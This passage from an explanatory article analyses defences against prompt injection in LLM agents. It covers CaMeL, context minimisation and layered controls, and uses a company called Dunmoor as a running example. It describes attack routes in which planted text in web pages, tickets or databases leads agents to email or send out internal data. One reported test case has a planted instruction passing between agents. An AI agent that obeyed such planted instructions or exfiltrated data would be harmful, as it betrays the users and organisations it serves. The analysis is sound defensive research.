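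*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only steps that appear in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, if the plan says to offer a refund when a web page reports a recall, whoever writes the page can trigger refunds.

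*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal account of information flow in such systems. In its example, an injected prompt can't change an email's subject or body, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted because it came from someone else's message. The body is safe there only because it doesn't depend on the untrusted message. In the Dunmoor request, the body summarises web pages, so whoever wrote those pages can influence it.

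CaMeL doesn't protect against false information that a correct plan retrieves. If someone posts on a forum that running a pump dry will clear a jam, an assistant that reads the post can follow its plan exactly, pass every policy check, and email a customer advice that ruins the pump.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does little to stop a user who wants forbidden text. It might not stop a training-data poisoner either, if the trigger is something users write, like the file path in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The privileged model would then read the trigger before it wrote the plan.

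Context minimisation, another design pattern, does address hostile users. Willison illustrates it with a chatbot that sells cars. The model first turns the customer's message into a database query. The software then removes the message from the context before the model writes its answer, which also removes any instruction to offer a large discount. The customer's text still shapes the query, so the software has to restrict what the query can retrieve.

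Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that each CaMeL policy checks one tool call when it happens, so it can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as resolving or escalating every incident before the agent finishes. Their extension turns the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

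### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They ran five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it.

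CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a task may require writing a program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Someone also has to write and update the policies. If the policies send too many decisions to the user, fatigue becomes a problem again.

On security, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each model in a simulated workplace.

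| Protection | Average attack success over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL extended to messages between agents | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably too weak to show how the model would do against a determined adversary. The researchers also switched off CaMeL's policies, so these results measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

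Every attack in the 0.2% succeeded in the same way. In a separate demonstration, the researchers protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent had the results summarised and put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the plan.

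Each agent had followed its own plan correctly. As with the two sessions at Dunmoor, the failure happened when untrusted text passed from one to the other and was no longer labelled as untrusted. A policy requiring the recipient's address to come from a trusted source might not have helped, because the notification agent received the address as part of a trusted request. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked the email.

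The researchers' remedy gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values in the data channel keep their labels. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. By late 2026, researchers were extending it and comparing other defences with it, but no company appears to have publicly described a commercial product that runs it. Companies may still use it privately or adopt parts of the design without the name. Dunmoor's staff tasks are repetitive, so its engineers could write a few fixed plans by hand, which would prevent some of the failures CaMeL has when a model writes a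 faulty program.

### Chu's proposition about layers

Chu's claim that a control can't work across layers rests on a formal argument. Chu assigns each layer i of an agent, such as its memory or its tools, a set Rᵢ of the things that attacks and defences at that layer deal with, and no two of these sets overlap. A "pure" defence at layer i reads only from Rᵢ. Chu's proposition is that if an attack introduces its payload only in Rⱼ, where j is a different layer, a pure defence at layer i doesn't make the attack any more likely to be detected or blocked.

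The proof is that the payload isn't in Rᵢ, so the defence receives the same input with or without the attack and can't respond differently. If "only in Rⱼ" means that the attack never affects anything in Rᵢ, the result is correct, but it follows almost directly from Chu's definitions, which already assume that the defence can't see the attack.

Chu's wording, however, refers to where an attack introduces its payload, and an attack that starts in one layer can have effects in another. A false note in Dunmoor's case summary starts in the memory layer, but if the assistant follows it, the assistant sends the tool layer a request to email customer records. A rule that checks only tool requests can block that email without examining the memory. The proposition therefore doesn't apply to most attacks that end in an action, and Chu agrees that dangerous attacks often cross several layers.

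Engineers can identify controls that won't stop an attack by listing what each control checks and where the attack would leave a trace. If the two lists don't overlap, the control can't help. For example, a filter on customers' messages can't catch a forum post, and a check on outgoing mail can't catch false repair advice on a customer's screen.

Chu goes further and says that every layer needs a defence, because an attacker will choose a layer without one. That doesn't follow for an attack that must pass through a particular point, whichever layer it starts in. A reliable control at that point can stop the attack by itself. Extra controls are still worthwhile if that one might fail or the engineers might have missed a route around it.

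### Cutting a link and leaving another route

In the attack on Dunmoor's assistant, hostile text can enter a staff session through a forum post or a support ticket. The internal tickets can leave by email. If the search tool opens any address the model writes, they can also leave in a web request, which makes four possible combinations of entry and exit.

| Change at Dunmoor | Routes left |
|---|---|
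| No web pages in the model's context | Two, both starting with a ticket |
| Email only to the customer who filed the ticket | Two, both ending in a web request |
| That email rule, and no web requests after the session opens a ticket | None of the four |

Restricting email stops the whole attack only if the system has no other way to send data out. If it can also make web requests, the attacker can use those to extract the tickets instead.

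The last change resembles a one-way switch that Meta describes, in which an agent uses the internet first and then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The change would inconvenience staff, who would have to do all their web searches before opening a ticket. It would also fail if the session could save ticket contents to memory that a later session with web access could read.

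Dunmoor will probably find it easier to control the ways out of the assistant than the ways in. Anyone on the internet can write a page, and a new review section or partner website would add a way in without any change to the assistant. Outgoing mail and web requests pass through software that Dunmoor chose, so its engineers can list these channels and put a check on each. They would have to update the list whenever the assistant gained a tool. For example, if staff sessions could create calendar invitations, the assistant could send ticket contents to an outsider in one, and neither the email rule nor the limit on web requests would stop it.
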